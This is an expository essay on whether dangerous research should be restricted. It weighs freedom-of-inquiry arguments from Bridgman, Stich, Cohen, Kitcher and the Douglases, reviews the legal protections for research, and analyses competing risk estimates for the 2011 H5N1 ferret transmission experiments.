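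A pause in only some countries would be a much worse trade-off than the pause in Clancy's model. The United States pays for about 23 per cent of the world's research and development. If it stopped alone, people everywhere would lose the benefits of that work, but researchers elsewhere could still make the dangerous discoveries, perhaps only slightly later. An engineered virus would spread beyond the country where it was made. Governments that feared falling behind a rival would have a strong reason to continue in secret, and even laboratories that wanted to stop would need a way to trust one another.

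A year's pause would at best postpone the dangerous period by a year. Avoiding it altogether would require stopping the relevant research permanently, and Clancy's figures for a single year can't be multiplied to estimate the effects of that. He expected a permanent halt to slow growth far more severely, because engineers would eventually run out of discoveries to develop. Humanity would also still have its existing nuclear weapons and biological knowledge, but no new research on how to defend against them.

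## Does freedom of inquiry protect dangerous research?

When a government closes a laboratory or a funder turns down an experiment, scientists sometimes object that the decision violates freedom of inquiry. People use that phrase for at least three things: the freedom to ask a question, the freedom to use a particular method to answer it, and a claim to public money for the work. The first doesn't imply the other two. A man is free to wonder what lies under his neighbour's lawn, but that doesn't give him a right to dig it up or to have the town pay for the digging.

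### Bridgman's claim

The physicist Percy Bridgman made one of the strongest claims for freedom of inquiry in a 1947 essay, when many physicists were asking how far they were to blame for the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, quotes him as writing that "the artificial limitations of tools or subject matter are unthinkable". He thought that understanding nature takes everything people are capable of, so they cannot accept any handicap. As Douglas reads him, he also thought that society gains so much from knowledge that it should release scientists from other moral and social demands.

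J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, came to a similar view for a different reason. In *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he said that no scientist can hope to work out what his research will do for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge, so a scientist's true responsibility was to "the integrity and vigor of his science". He did not think this would make anyone safer, and said it would be tragically naive to expect it to ensure that people used science well.

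Similar claims came up in the 1970s, when the public debated recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms. In *The Recombinant DNA Debate* (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich gave two counterexamples to an unqualified right of inquiry. Few people would let a researcher study the sex lives of American professors in Stich's bedroom without Stich's consent, however sincere the researcher's interest. Nor would anyone let him give small children massive doses of plutonium to see what happened. Stich concluded that freedom of inquiry is a qualified right that must sometimes give way to other rights and principles.

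He also noticed that defenders of recombinant DNA research rarely claimed an absolute freedom of inquiry. Their opponents usually raised that argument, in order to refute it. Refuting it therefore did little to weaken the case for the research, which rested mostly on its expected benefits.

Both of Stich's counterexamples concern methods. The researcher could send the professors an anonymous questionnaire, and he could learn something about plutonium from the records of past accidents. The examples refute Bridgman's claim about tools but not his claim about subject matter. That is enough to justify stopping an experiment that might let a virus escape, because the danger comes from how the scientists are working, but not research whose findings somebody could misuse however carefully the scientists obtained them.

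### Cohen's threshold

If the right to inquire is qualified, people need to know when it gives way. Freedom of inquiry would add nothing if a study could be stopped whenever its expected harm exceeded its expected benefit, because a scientist would then have to pass the same test as someone who wants to build a dam.

In 1977 the philosopher Carl Cohen defended a stronger protection. As Stich reports it, inquiry should stay free until the harm exceeds the benefit by some set amount, and only beyond that point should the comparison decide. Let H be the expected harm, B the expected benefit and T the threshold. A plain comparison stops research when

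H − B > 0,

and Cohen's rule stops it when

H − B > T.

Suppose the threshold T, the most net harm society will accept to leave scientists free, is 50. If a study has an expected harm of 40 and an expected benefit of 30, the plain comparison would forbid it, but Cohen's rule would allow it because the net harm is only 10. If the expected harm were 100, both rules would forbid it.

Requiring a study's estimated net harm to pass a threshold before stopping it can be sensible because the estimates are unreliable. If reviewers are often wrong by 20 or 30, an estimated net harm of 10 is weak evidence that a study is harmful on balance. Without a threshold, a reviewer who disliked the research for some other reason could stop it by making his estimates slightly more pessimistic. These reasons would not apply if the estimates were perfect, but someone who values free inquiry for its own sake would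 still keep the threshold, much as people keep a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good.

The rule can allow a lot of harm in total. If ten studies each have a net expected harm of 40, all ten may go ahead, with a combined net expected harm of 400. The rule also leaves open how high the threshold should be.

The exact threshold may matter very little for research that might start a pandemic, because estimates of the risk differ so widely. At the higher probability that Lipsitch and Inglesby considered, one laboratory's work on dangerous influenza strains has an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths a year. On Fouchier's estimate, the expected toll is far below one. With a threshold of 50 deaths, the work would pass easily on Fouchier's figures, but on Lipsitch and Inglesby's it would fail unless it could be expected to save a great many lives. Appealing to freedom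 of inquiry cannot settle which estimate is right.

People could also count harms more heavily than benefits, which would tilt the comparison against research. Stich thinks this is right in many situations. Most of us feel no strong obligation to pay a neighbour's $5,000 gambling debt, even if his creditors will shoot him otherwise. But we have a very strong obligation not to shoot him ourselves, even if sparing him means losing a $5,000 car.

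To apply this rule to research, we have to know who would be harmed, and that depends on what would normally have happened. Suppose a line of research would save many people and kill a few. If the research would normally continue, a ban harms the people it would have saved. If it would not normally happen, allowing it harms the few who die. Stich saw no way to choose between these descriptions for recombinant DNA research, so he did not think we could apply the rule to it. The difficulty seems smaller for laboratory accidents. Most people would say that a laboratory that infects its neighbours has harmed them, whereas one that closes before finding a cure has only failed to help.

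### Mill's harm principle and Kitcher

Mill's *harm principle* is that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. He gave opinions very wide protection, but not in all circumstances. In *On Liberty*, he wrote that newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a speaker may deserve punishment for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Running an experiment is even further from merely holding an opinion than addressing a mob is. If an experiment endangers other people, the harm principle allows the state to consider stopping it, but doesn't imply that the state should.

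In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that Mill's principles also count against some research that endangers nobody's health. On his reading, Mill cared most about the freedom to choose and pursue one's own idea of a good life. Research that led people to regard a disadvantaged group as naturally inferior could reduce that freedom for the group's members. Kitcher was thinking of studies of whether women or racial minorities are by nature less suited to prominent positions.

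Kitcher's argument depends on two asymmetries. The *political asymmetry* is that these groups have much to lose and little to gain. If people take the evidence to show natural inferiority, old prejudices revive and governments cut programmes that promote equal opportunity. If they take it to show the opposite, hardly anything improves. The *epistemic asymmetry* is that people believe claims of inferiority more readily than the evidence warrants. In the cases that worried him most, someone using good methods would give the claim about even odds, but most people would treat it as almost certain.

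To see how these combine, suppose that a group will lose 10 if people accept such a claim and gain 1 if they reject it. A study has a 10 per cent chance of supporting the claim, a 10 per cent chance of refuting it, and an 80 per cent chance of being inconclusive. If people ignore inconclusive results, the group's expected loss is 0.9. But if they treat inconclusive results as support, they have a 90 per cent chance of accepting the claim, and the expected loss rises to 8.9.

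A critic might say that the same reasoning would have stopped Galileo and Darwin, who also upset people. Kitcher replied that nearly everyone in their societies disagreed with them, so the bias ran against their conclusions. Researchers who report racial differences today may contradict what people say in public but often agree with what people believe in private. This claim about a particular society could be false, and Kitcher admitted that it would take a lot of sociological work to show that the political asymmetry holds in any actual dispute.

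He concluded that scientists should not do research that meets his conditions, but that governments should not ban it either. A ban would look like an attempt to hide an uncomfortable truth, and would let supporters of the research present themselves as Galileo's heirs. The group the ban was meant to protect could end up worse off. He doubted that withdrawing public money would work any better.

The remaining option is for scientists to discourage such work among themselves. Elizabeth Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, objects that this fails for the same reason as a ban. Anyone who suspects that officials are hiding the truth can suspect the same of a profession that discourages the research. Informal standards also don't stop scientists who ignore them. Victor thinks explicit rules at least give vulnerable people some protection, as the rules on experiments with human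 subjects do.

Her objection is convincing, but Kitcher had anticipated much of it. He expected scientists who were attracted to this research to find reasons to dismiss his argument, and he warned that even publishing it might do harm. He therefore had no reliable way to put his moral conclusion into practice. Victor prefers explicit rules, but she would still need to show that they protect people more than the resulting suspicion hurts them. Aikin and Talisse also call Kitcher's proposal inadequate and suggest norms for communicating controversial findings.

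Informal limits on research are already common. *Forbidden knowledge*, based on interviews with 41 academic researchers, argues that such limits arise in scientists' everyday work as well as from formal controls. Unwritten limits are hard to challenge because nobody has to announce or justify them.

Kitcher's worry about bans has much less force for research on dangerous pathogens. A ban on making a virus more contagious might lead people to suspect a cover-up, but their suspicion would not make anyone ill. The more serious worry is that a would-be attacker might learn from the ban which experiments to try.

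### Are scientists exempt from ordinary responsibility?

Heather Douglas argues that scientists have the same responsibility as everyone else for harm they could have foreseen. People are *reckless* if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and *negligent* if they create one without noticing it when they should have. A farmer who sets fire to a dry field without thinking about how to contain it is negligent. If he knows that the fire may well spread and lights it anyway, he is reckless. In both cases he is to blame if the fire burns down his neighbour's barn.

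Some jobs reduce a person's ordinary responsibilities. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about a client's past crimes, because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering them. But in science, often nobody else can foresee what could go wrong. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, physicists worried that it might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. One of them, Hans Bethe, worked out that this was impossible. Douglas asks who outside the project could have thought of the danger and ruled it out.

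If society appointed overseers to take on scientists' responsibility for considering the consequences of their research, the overseers would have to follow every stage of a project and have the power to overrule the scientists. This is because scientists make important choices throughout, including how to interpret their data. Scientists would then lose the independence that Bridgman wanted to protect. Douglas concludes that scientists can either think about the consequences themselves or give up much of their freedom to people who will.

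Douglas is right that scientists often know most about the dangers of their work, but they also have an interest in continuing it. Fouchier estimated the risk in his own laboratory to be far lower than his critics did. He may have been right, but people who would share the risk could reasonably want somebody else to check. Douglas accepts that scientists can share some of the responsibility with others, as they already do with ethics boards.

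She thinks the vast majority of research should continue, sometimes with changes, and that forbidding a piece of knowledge is very hard to justify. Nobody can be sure what a project will discover, and there are usually other ways to limit the harm.

In writing about dual-use research, Thomas Douglas uses *scientific isolationism* to mean the view that people can make decisions about science without morally assessing how others are likely to use the results. He distinguishes this from *scientific libertarianism*, the view that the state should leave scientists broadly free to choose their aims and methods. Someone who thinks a government has no right to censor a paper can still think its author should not publish it.

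Isolationism would be strange in most other occupations. We expect arms manufacturers to consider what their customers will do with the weapons, and we expect the same of a company whose cleaning chemicals could be used to make illegal drugs. People can also use knowledge well or badly, so isolationists need to explain why scientists are different.

Isolationists might say that knowledge is valuable in itself. Thomas Douglas replies that this doesn't make its uses irrelevant unless its value outweighs everything else. If it did, governments should pay for schools and hospitals only as far as they helped science. Isolationists might also say, like Oppenheimer, that nobody can predict how people will use a discovery. But a government deciding whether to allow the sale of weapons to rebels in a civil war would have to consider what the rebels might do with them, even though that is also hard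 to predict.

Another argument for allowing dangerous research is that if one scientist holds back, somebody else will soon make the same discovery. This is sometimes true, but the influenza researchers who stopped their experiments in 2012 delayed that work by up to a year, which might be long enough to prepare new rules or defences.

Thomas Douglas takes most seriously the idea that scientists and regulators should divide the moral work. Regulators, with help from security experts, could assess possible misuse for whole types of research while scientists concentrated on science. But when he wrote in 2014, most ethics committees looked only at how researchers would carry out a study, not how others might misuse the findings. Even if regulators did their part, he argues, scientists should at least briefly consider misuse when the danger is clear and severe. Doing so could prevent a disaster,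 and most scientists could still ignore the question most of the time, though not in the dangerous cases where they would most want an exemption.

### Who knows enough to forbid research?

The philosopher Deborah Johnson has pointed out that people who forbid research lack the foresight God had when he forbade Adam and Eve to eat from the tree of knowledge. They have only partial knowledge, just as scientists do, so they can be wrong about both the danger of the research and what the world will lose if it is forbidden. She also argues that someone's values always influence which knowledge scientists produce. In her view, arguments about what to forbid distract from the more important question of who chooses the direction of science, and how.

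Partial knowledge is a reason to make bans on experiments easy to review, so that people can lift them if they learn that the danger was smaller than they thought. It is not in itself a reason to allow an experiment, because a committee that approves one also acts on partial knowledge.

Johnson's point is hardest to answer for those who would restrict questions as well as methods. In *The Presumptions of Science*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer (1978) asked whether some knowledge might be "inopportune", meaning that having it too early could harm a society. Restricting research on this basis would give inquiry the least protection of any view considered here. Officials would need to predict roughly what scientists would discover and what society would do with it, and Stich doubted that anyone could do this well enough.

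### What the law protects

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, commits states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, interprets this in *General comment No. 25* (2020) to mean that researchers should be free to choose their aims and methods, and to leave a project if their conscience requires it. But the committee adds that this freedom is "not absolute". A state may limit it by law to promote the general welfare, as long as the burden of the limit does not outweigh its benefit. If several measures would work, the state has to choose the least restrictive.

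Suppose a government wants to stop a laboratory from making a virus more contagious. If the scientists could answer the same question with a harmless virus, the government should require that instead of banning the whole line of research.

The committee treats methods and subject matter differently. It accepts that limits on how scientists work can be necessary, particularly to protect people who take part in a study. States already set many such limits. According to New Humanist, animal experiments in Britain require separate licences for the scientist, the laboratory and the research programme. But the committee places a "strict burden of justification" on any state that wants to limit the content of research. Bridgman's claim about subject matter therefore has some support in human rights law, though only as a strong presumption. Unlike Bridgman, the committee gives everyone, not just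 scientists, a right to take part in decisions about the direction of science.

The committee's interpretation is non-binding, according to Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*. The United States signed the treaty in 1977 but has never ratified it, so American scientists have to look elsewhere for protection.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, which covers much of what scientists say and publish. Whether it covers experiments is less clear. One argument is that scientists have to do research to have anything to say, so the right to speak must include a right to investigate. Victor cites a legal scholar's reply that experiments apply scientific ideas rather than communicate them. Similarly, a reporter's right to publish a story does not allow her to break into an office to get it.

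If experiments have weaker protection than publications, the US government can stop a dangerous experiment more easily than the publication of its results. This helps prevent accidents, because a pathogen could escape during the experiment, but it helps less with misuse, because the finding may do most of its harm after publication. A government worried about misuse therefore has a reason to intervene before the work starts, when it knows least about what the scientists will find.

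Scientists have a much weaker claim to public money. A medical-ethics post on a BMJ blog argues that the right to publish means nobody may deliberately stop you without good reason, but that nobody is entitled to go to conferences or even to do science. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does expect states to support science, including with well-resourced research infrastructure. But a state can do that and still reject a particular proposal, as funders routinely do.

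Refusing to fund research can have much the same effect as banning it if the government is the only likely funder, as American researchers on gun violence discovered after 1996. Officials should therefore have a good reason for excluding a whole line of research, even if they need a stronger one to prohibit it. But a refusal does not stop anyone who can pay for the work privately. The 2026 US policy on high-risk life sciences research has this limitation because it relies on federal funding, yet an experiment that could start a pandemic would be just as dangerous in a laboratory that took no public money.

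## Can the dangers and benefits of one line of research be judged in advance?

Anyone who stops a line of research before it starts has to predict what harm it could do and what people would lose without it. John von Neumann and Stephen Stich gave different reasons for doubting that anyone can make these predictions.

### Lions and lambs

In *Can we survive technology?*, published in Fortune, von Neumann (1955) noted that nuclear reactors would soon produce electricity at competitive prices, but that most of the work on them so far had gone into making plutonium for weapons. He thought such overlaps were typical. LawSnap's *Can We Survive Technology* quotes his view that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could destabilise the world. Clancy quotes him as writing that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Governments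 had tried hard to keep secret military science separate from open science, and had managed it for perhaps five years at a time.

Von Neumann was writing about whole technologies over long periods. Even if he was right, a five-year delay might be worthwhile, and Clancy suggests it could be quite valuable now if AI is about to transform society. People may also recognise a particular experiment as dangerous even when they cannot sort a whole technology into safe and dangerous parts.

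Stich doubted that people can predict even what kind of knowledge a line of research will produce. His example was restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to cut up the DNA of invading viruses. These enzymes made recombinant DNA research possible, although biologists had considered them an unexciting backwater and those who studied them were not trying to join DNA from different organisms. Someone who wanted to prevent recombinant DNA research would have seen no reason to stop the work on enzymes. Stich argued that the knowledge a future tyrant would need to redesign human beings could likewise come from almost any branch of molecular biology, so anyone determined to prevent it would have to stop research in the whole field.

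He also found it odd that people who expect governments to fail to prevent the misuse of knowledge expect them to enforce a ban on discovering it. This argument is less convincing for research on pathogens, because a ban has to work on only a fairly small number of laboratories, many of which depend on public grants. Preventing misuse means stopping everyone who might ever read the results and be able to apply them.

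### When the danger is the aim

Biologists studying restriction enzymes found a powerful tool by accident, but the influenza researchers in the ferret studies set out to make H5N1 bird flu more contagious. *A Plea for Caution*, a 2012 comment on their work, points out that "the whole point of the exercise was to mimic adaptation to humans". A reviewer could therefore have foreseen the hazard of having a more contagious virus in the laboratory if the experiments succeeded, even without predicting what else the researchers would learn.

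A reviewer who looks only at a study's aims will miss some dangerous work. In 2001, Australian scientists who were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had instead made a mousepox virus that could kill even vaccinated mice. Stich's argument applies well to cases like this. But people can foresee some hazards, and those are still worth considering.

### Is a possible catastrophe enough?

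Recognising a hazard is only the first step in judging research, because almost anything could conceivably cause a disaster. In 1977 Anthony Mazzocchi, a trade union spokesman, said of recombinant DNA that if a catastrophe had "even the smallest possibility of occurring", people had to assume it would occur. Stich called this kind of argument a sophistry. The next compound a chemist makes might be a carcinogen that nobody can contain, and an experiment in pollinating plants might produce a weed that ruins the world's grain harvest. If the bare possibility of catastrophe were enough to rule out research, nearly all of it would have to stop.

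Stich compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which Pascal recommended belief in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation is too terrible to risk. But there might instead be a jealous god who damns only Christians. Similarly, giving up research might lead to catastrophe. If the climate changed quickly, people might need to alter crops fast to prevent a famine, and without the research they would not know how.

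The size of the probability therefore matters. A one in a trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people means 0.008 expected deaths, while a one in 10,000 chance means 800,000. Someone who regards extinction as worse than the sum of the deaths would want a larger margin of safety, but would still have to distinguish between these two cases.

Stich took seriously a more moderate principle, that an activity should stop unless people know with considerable assurance that it is very unlikely to end in disaster. Researchers would need evidence of safety, but not certainty. The principle's weakness, as he noted, is that it ignores the activity's benefits.

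### Multiplying the steps

People can sometimes put a limit on the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Stich pointed out that a new bacterium could cause an epidemic only if scientists made a dangerous one and it then escaped, survived outside and competed successfully with the microbes already there. The probability of the epidemic is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened.

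Suppose experiments show that the chance of escape is 1 in 100 and the chance of surviving outside is 1 in 50. The chance of an epidemic is then at most 1 in 5,000, even if the chances of the other steps are unknown. If the most pessimistic competent scientists put those chances at 1 in 10 and 1 in 4, the limit falls to 1 in 200,000. If the research is worth doing at that level of risk, it is also worth doing on any more optimistic estimate.

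This was reassuring about recombinant DNA because some of the steps were very unlikely. But researchers who try to make a virus more contagious are trying to make one of those steps happen. If they succeed, most of the remaining protection comes from keeping the virus in the laboratory and stopping its spread if it gets out.

Suppose the chance of an escape is 0.2 per cent for each year that a laboratory does this work, and an escaped virus has a 10 per cent chance of spreading out of control. The chance of a disaster is then 0.02 per cent per laboratory-year, which may sound acceptable. But if twenty laboratories work for ten years, that makes 200 laboratory-years, and the chance of at least one disaster is

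1 − (1 − 0.0002)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 per cent. Over 2,000 laboratory-years it would be about 33 per cent. A committee that considers one laboratory's application for one year sees only the 0.02 per cent.

### How much more should harm count?

After estimating the harms and benefits, people still have to decide how to compare them. Stich imagined a vaccination programme that would save 100,000 lives but kill 1,000 people who would otherwise have lived. Many people feel uneasy about it, and if it killed 50,000, a significant number would refuse to go ahead even though it would save more people than it killed. They seem to count harms more heavily than benefits. Stich could not apply that rule to recombinant DNA because he had no baseline, or normal course of events, to measure harm against.

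Whether research should go ahead can depend on the baseline, meaning what would normally happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a line of research is expected to save 1,000 lives and cause 500 deaths, and that harms count three times as much as benefits. If the research would not normally happen, allowing it causes 500 deaths, which count as 1,500 against the 1,000 lives saved, so it should not go ahead. But if the research would normally continue, banning it harms the 1,000 people it would have saved, who count as 3,000 against the 500 lives saved by the ban, so it should go ahead.

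When the imbalance is large enough, the choice of baseline doesn't affect whether a ban is right. If the same research were expected to kill 5,000 people, a ban would be right from either baseline, because 5,000 is more than three times 1,000. So people may agree about very dangerous research without settling what would normally have happened, as long as they can roughly agree on the risk, which they could not do for H5N1.

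### The ferret experiments

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made an H5N1 virus that could spread easily between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin soon presented similar results. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams. People rarely catch H5N1, and those who do almost always catch it from birds. *Dangerous Science* (Rozell, 2020) cites estimates that it kills between 1 and 60 per cent of the people it infects. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about 0.1 per cent of the people they infected, yet each caused more than a million deaths.

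Supporters of the experiments wanted to find out how easily H5N1 could become a serious threat naturally, since some experts doubted that it ever would. Critics feared that a release from a laboratory would start a pandemic that had not yet occurred naturally. In November 2011 the dispute turned to publication, when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended leaving the methods out of both papers. The board, formed in 2005, had never before recommended restricting a publication. Supporters of the recommendation worried that the full papers would help skilled terrorists. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence under a law meant to prevent the spread of weapons.

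In February 2012 an expert panel at the World Health Organization recommended publishing the papers in full. The board reviewed revised versions in March and agreed, although six of its eighteen voting members opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper. According to Rozell, critics thought the board had given in to pressure from scientists.

The board met after the viruses had been made and the audience in Malta had heard that the experiment worked, so its advice came too late to prevent the most serious dangers. To reduce them, someone would have had to judge the experiments before they began, using estimates of what might happen.

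### A gap of 40 million

The best-known estimate of the danger, from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), is a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a global outbreak for each laboratory-year. They multiplied the probability of a staff infection by the probability that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. US records showed four infections among staff of high-security laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Models of how flu spreads put the second probability at between 5 and 60 per cent.

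To estimate the deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected. This works out at about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (Their published range starts at 2 million, which seems to be a slip. Their lowest expected toll is 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, and at a probability of 0.01 per cent that requires a pandemic that kills 20 million.)

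Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these records came from ordinary high-security laboratories, while his staff worked with the virus only inside airtight cabinets. He made seven changes to the calculation, which together lowered the estimated risk by a factor of about 40 million, to one outbreak in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed all seven changes in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

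| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, and counts by worker instead of by laboratory | 14 | Finding no viral infections in a limited record does not show that the rate is that low |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Some reduction is fair, but the figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The records already include vaccinated workers, so this partly counts the protection twice |
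| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | The same, and the drugs may not work on a new strain |
| Infected staff give off less virus, because of the vaccine and drugs | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic, even if both work |
| Quarantine | 100 | There are no data for this, and it works only if somebody notices the infection |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | This undermines the reason for doing the experiment |

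The first row depends on how to interpret a record with no accidents. Fouchier treated zero viral infections as fewer than one. But if the true rate were 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent a year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. The record is therefore compatible with a rate almost as high as the one he was trying to correct.

The most important weakness in Fouchier's calculation is that he multiplied the effects of the precautions as if each would work whether or not the others did. Several of them fail together if nobody notices that a worker has caught the virus. Suppose that drugs and quarantine reduce the chance of an outbreak by a factor of 10,000 when someone notices the infection, and do nothing otherwise. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the overall reduction is only about tenfold, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the unnoticed infections.

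Accidents can also expose people outside a high-security laboratory, where its airtight cabinets and other precautions don't protect them. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed three incidents involving anthrax, Ebola and bird flu. In each case, according to Lipsitch and Inglesby, staff had moved dangerous material from a high-security laboratory to another laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe.

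Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may exaggerate the risk in an unusually careful one, and his critics accepted that an assessor should allow for this. But the risk would not be negligible even if his laboratory were 50 times safer than average. With every other input at the lowest value in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the expected toll would still be about 34 deaths for each year of work. Getting it close to zero requires either the large reductions for onward spread, which have the least evidence, or a virus that would spread poorly among people.

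Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, accepted Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year and applied it to 30 laboratories working for ten years, which gave a 0.03 per cent chance of at least one escape. With a 10 per cent chance that an escape would cause a pandemic, and 140 million deaths in such a pandemic, the expected toll was 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz wrote that no ethics board would approve a human-subjects study with that many expected deaths. However, if Klotz had also accepted Fouchier's figures for onward spread, the expected toll for all 30 laboratories over the decade would have been about one death. At the infection rate from the US records, the chance of at least one escape in that time would be 45 per cent.

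### Later estimates

The US government then paid $1.1 million for an independent assessment by Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. The firm compared research on modified strains with research on natural ones to find out how much the modification added to the risk, as its leader explained in a summary for the advisory board, Casagrande's *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016). The comparison matters because a small change may add little danger to a virus that already spreads easily among people but a great deal to one that never has.

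Rozell describes the draft, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. The firm concluded that most gain-of-function research was no riskier than work on existing wild strains. But for a strain as dangerous as the 1918 pandemic strain, it estimated that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. If each such pandemic killed 80 million, the expected toll would be about 6,000 to 140,000 deaths a year.

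*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, used Gryphon's work to estimate the worldwide risk. It started from a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent annual chance that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic, doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, and multiplied the result by four on the assumption that three-quarters of the research happens elsewhere. This gave 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. The doubling is the weakest step. Rozell reports that Gryphon found misuse to be about as dangerous as accidents if someone malicious stole infectious material at least once every 50 to 200 years, and nobody has the records to show whether thefts would happen that often.

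Klotz (2019) counted at least fourteen institutions that had made bird flu viruses able to spread through the air, and calculated a 16 to 21 per cent probability of at least one escape. If one escape in ten led to a pandemic, the risk of a pandemic would be about 2 per cent.

Fouchier had argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature, since natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. He may well be right about the next one, but the 2022 forecasting tournament that Clancy used asked about much deadlier events. Its superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 3.62 per cent chance that a natural one would. The experts also thought the engineered one was more likely. These forecasts include deliberate attacks, so they don't show that laboratory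 accidents are as dangerous as natural pathogens.

After Gryphon's assessment, the experts still disagreed about both the danger of the research and its usefulness. Baruch Fischhoff, an expert on risk who helped to plan a meeting about the assessment, said that anybody who expected such a contract to tell the country what to do was "just deluding themselves". In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), two members of the Gryphon team, called for more research on laboratory safety. Better records of how often workers catch the pathogens they study would cost little compared with a pandemic. By Good's theorem, such evidence is worth having because it could change the decision.

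### What would the experiment add?

Benefits are even harder to estimate than accidents. Rozell concluded that there is no reliable or universally acceptable way to put a value on research, and Gryphon calculated the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words. In 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby suggested an easier comparison, in which a funder asks how much more an experiment would achieve than safer work using the same money and effort. Funders make similar comparisons whenever they choose between applications.

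The comparison can reverse a decision. Suppose an experiment has an expected benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 60, so it seems worth doing. A safer study of the same problem would have a benefit of 80 and a harm of 1. Choosing the dangerous experiment would then add 20 to the benefit and 59 to the harm. If B₁ and H₁ are the benefit and harm of the dangerous experiment, and B₀ and H₀ those of the safest good alternative, the dangerous one is the better choice only if

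B₁ − B₀ > H₁ − H₀.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, based a similar requirement on the Nuremberg Code, the principles for human experiments drawn up after the trial of Nazi doctors. On their reading, researchers may put human life at risk only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method would provide them. Selgelid notes that Lipsitch and Galvani knew the Code was written for research on human subjects but thought its reasoning applied more widely. Applying it more widely seems right, since the people a pandemic would kill have agreed to less than the subjects of an ordinary trial.

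The possible benefits of flu research are large. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, published an estimate that pandemics of respiratory disease will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. A dangerous experiment that reduced these deaths by 1 per cent would save 25,000 lives a year. But if safer research could reduce them by 0.9 per cent, the dangerous experiment would save only 2,500 more.

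Supporters of the ferret experiments said the results would help officials decide which wild flu viruses to watch and which vaccines to prepare. According to Lipsitch and Inglesby, CDC experts reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding changes in local viruses that researchers had also seen in ferrets. This real use of the findings is a benefit only if those viruses were more dangerous than others, which nobody knows. No one has ever identified a pandemic flu strain before the pandemic began, and the strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs.

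Fouchier's defence also made the benefits harder to believe in. He had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but in 2015 he argued that it had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that if, for example, only a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to people, and nobody could tell which, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate but still be very high. Officials who used the results to look for dangerous wild viruses would then be misled three times out of four.

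The benefit hardest to get from safer work was proof that H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Some scientists said that only making such a virus could prove this definitively. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that the experiments had proved it for ferrets, but not for people. They also saw no sign that the proof had changed any government's plans. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine, and Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that others should have been preparing even without this proof.

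Five years after the papers came out, *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (Adam, Magee and colleagues, 2017) argued that the promised benefits had not yet appeared. This is some evidence against the forecasts of quick benefits, but five years is a short time in basic science, and far less than the 20 years Clancy allowed for a discovery to become a technology.

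Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that an experiment may have benefits nobody can foresee, but pointed out that the same is true of whatever scientists would do instead. Unforeseen benefits are a reason to do science, but defenders of a dangerous experiment can't use them to justify choosing it unless they can explain why it is more likely to produce them than the alternatives. Stich's example of restriction enzymes supports this, because their discovery transformed biology but came from work that hardly anyone thought exciting or dangerous.

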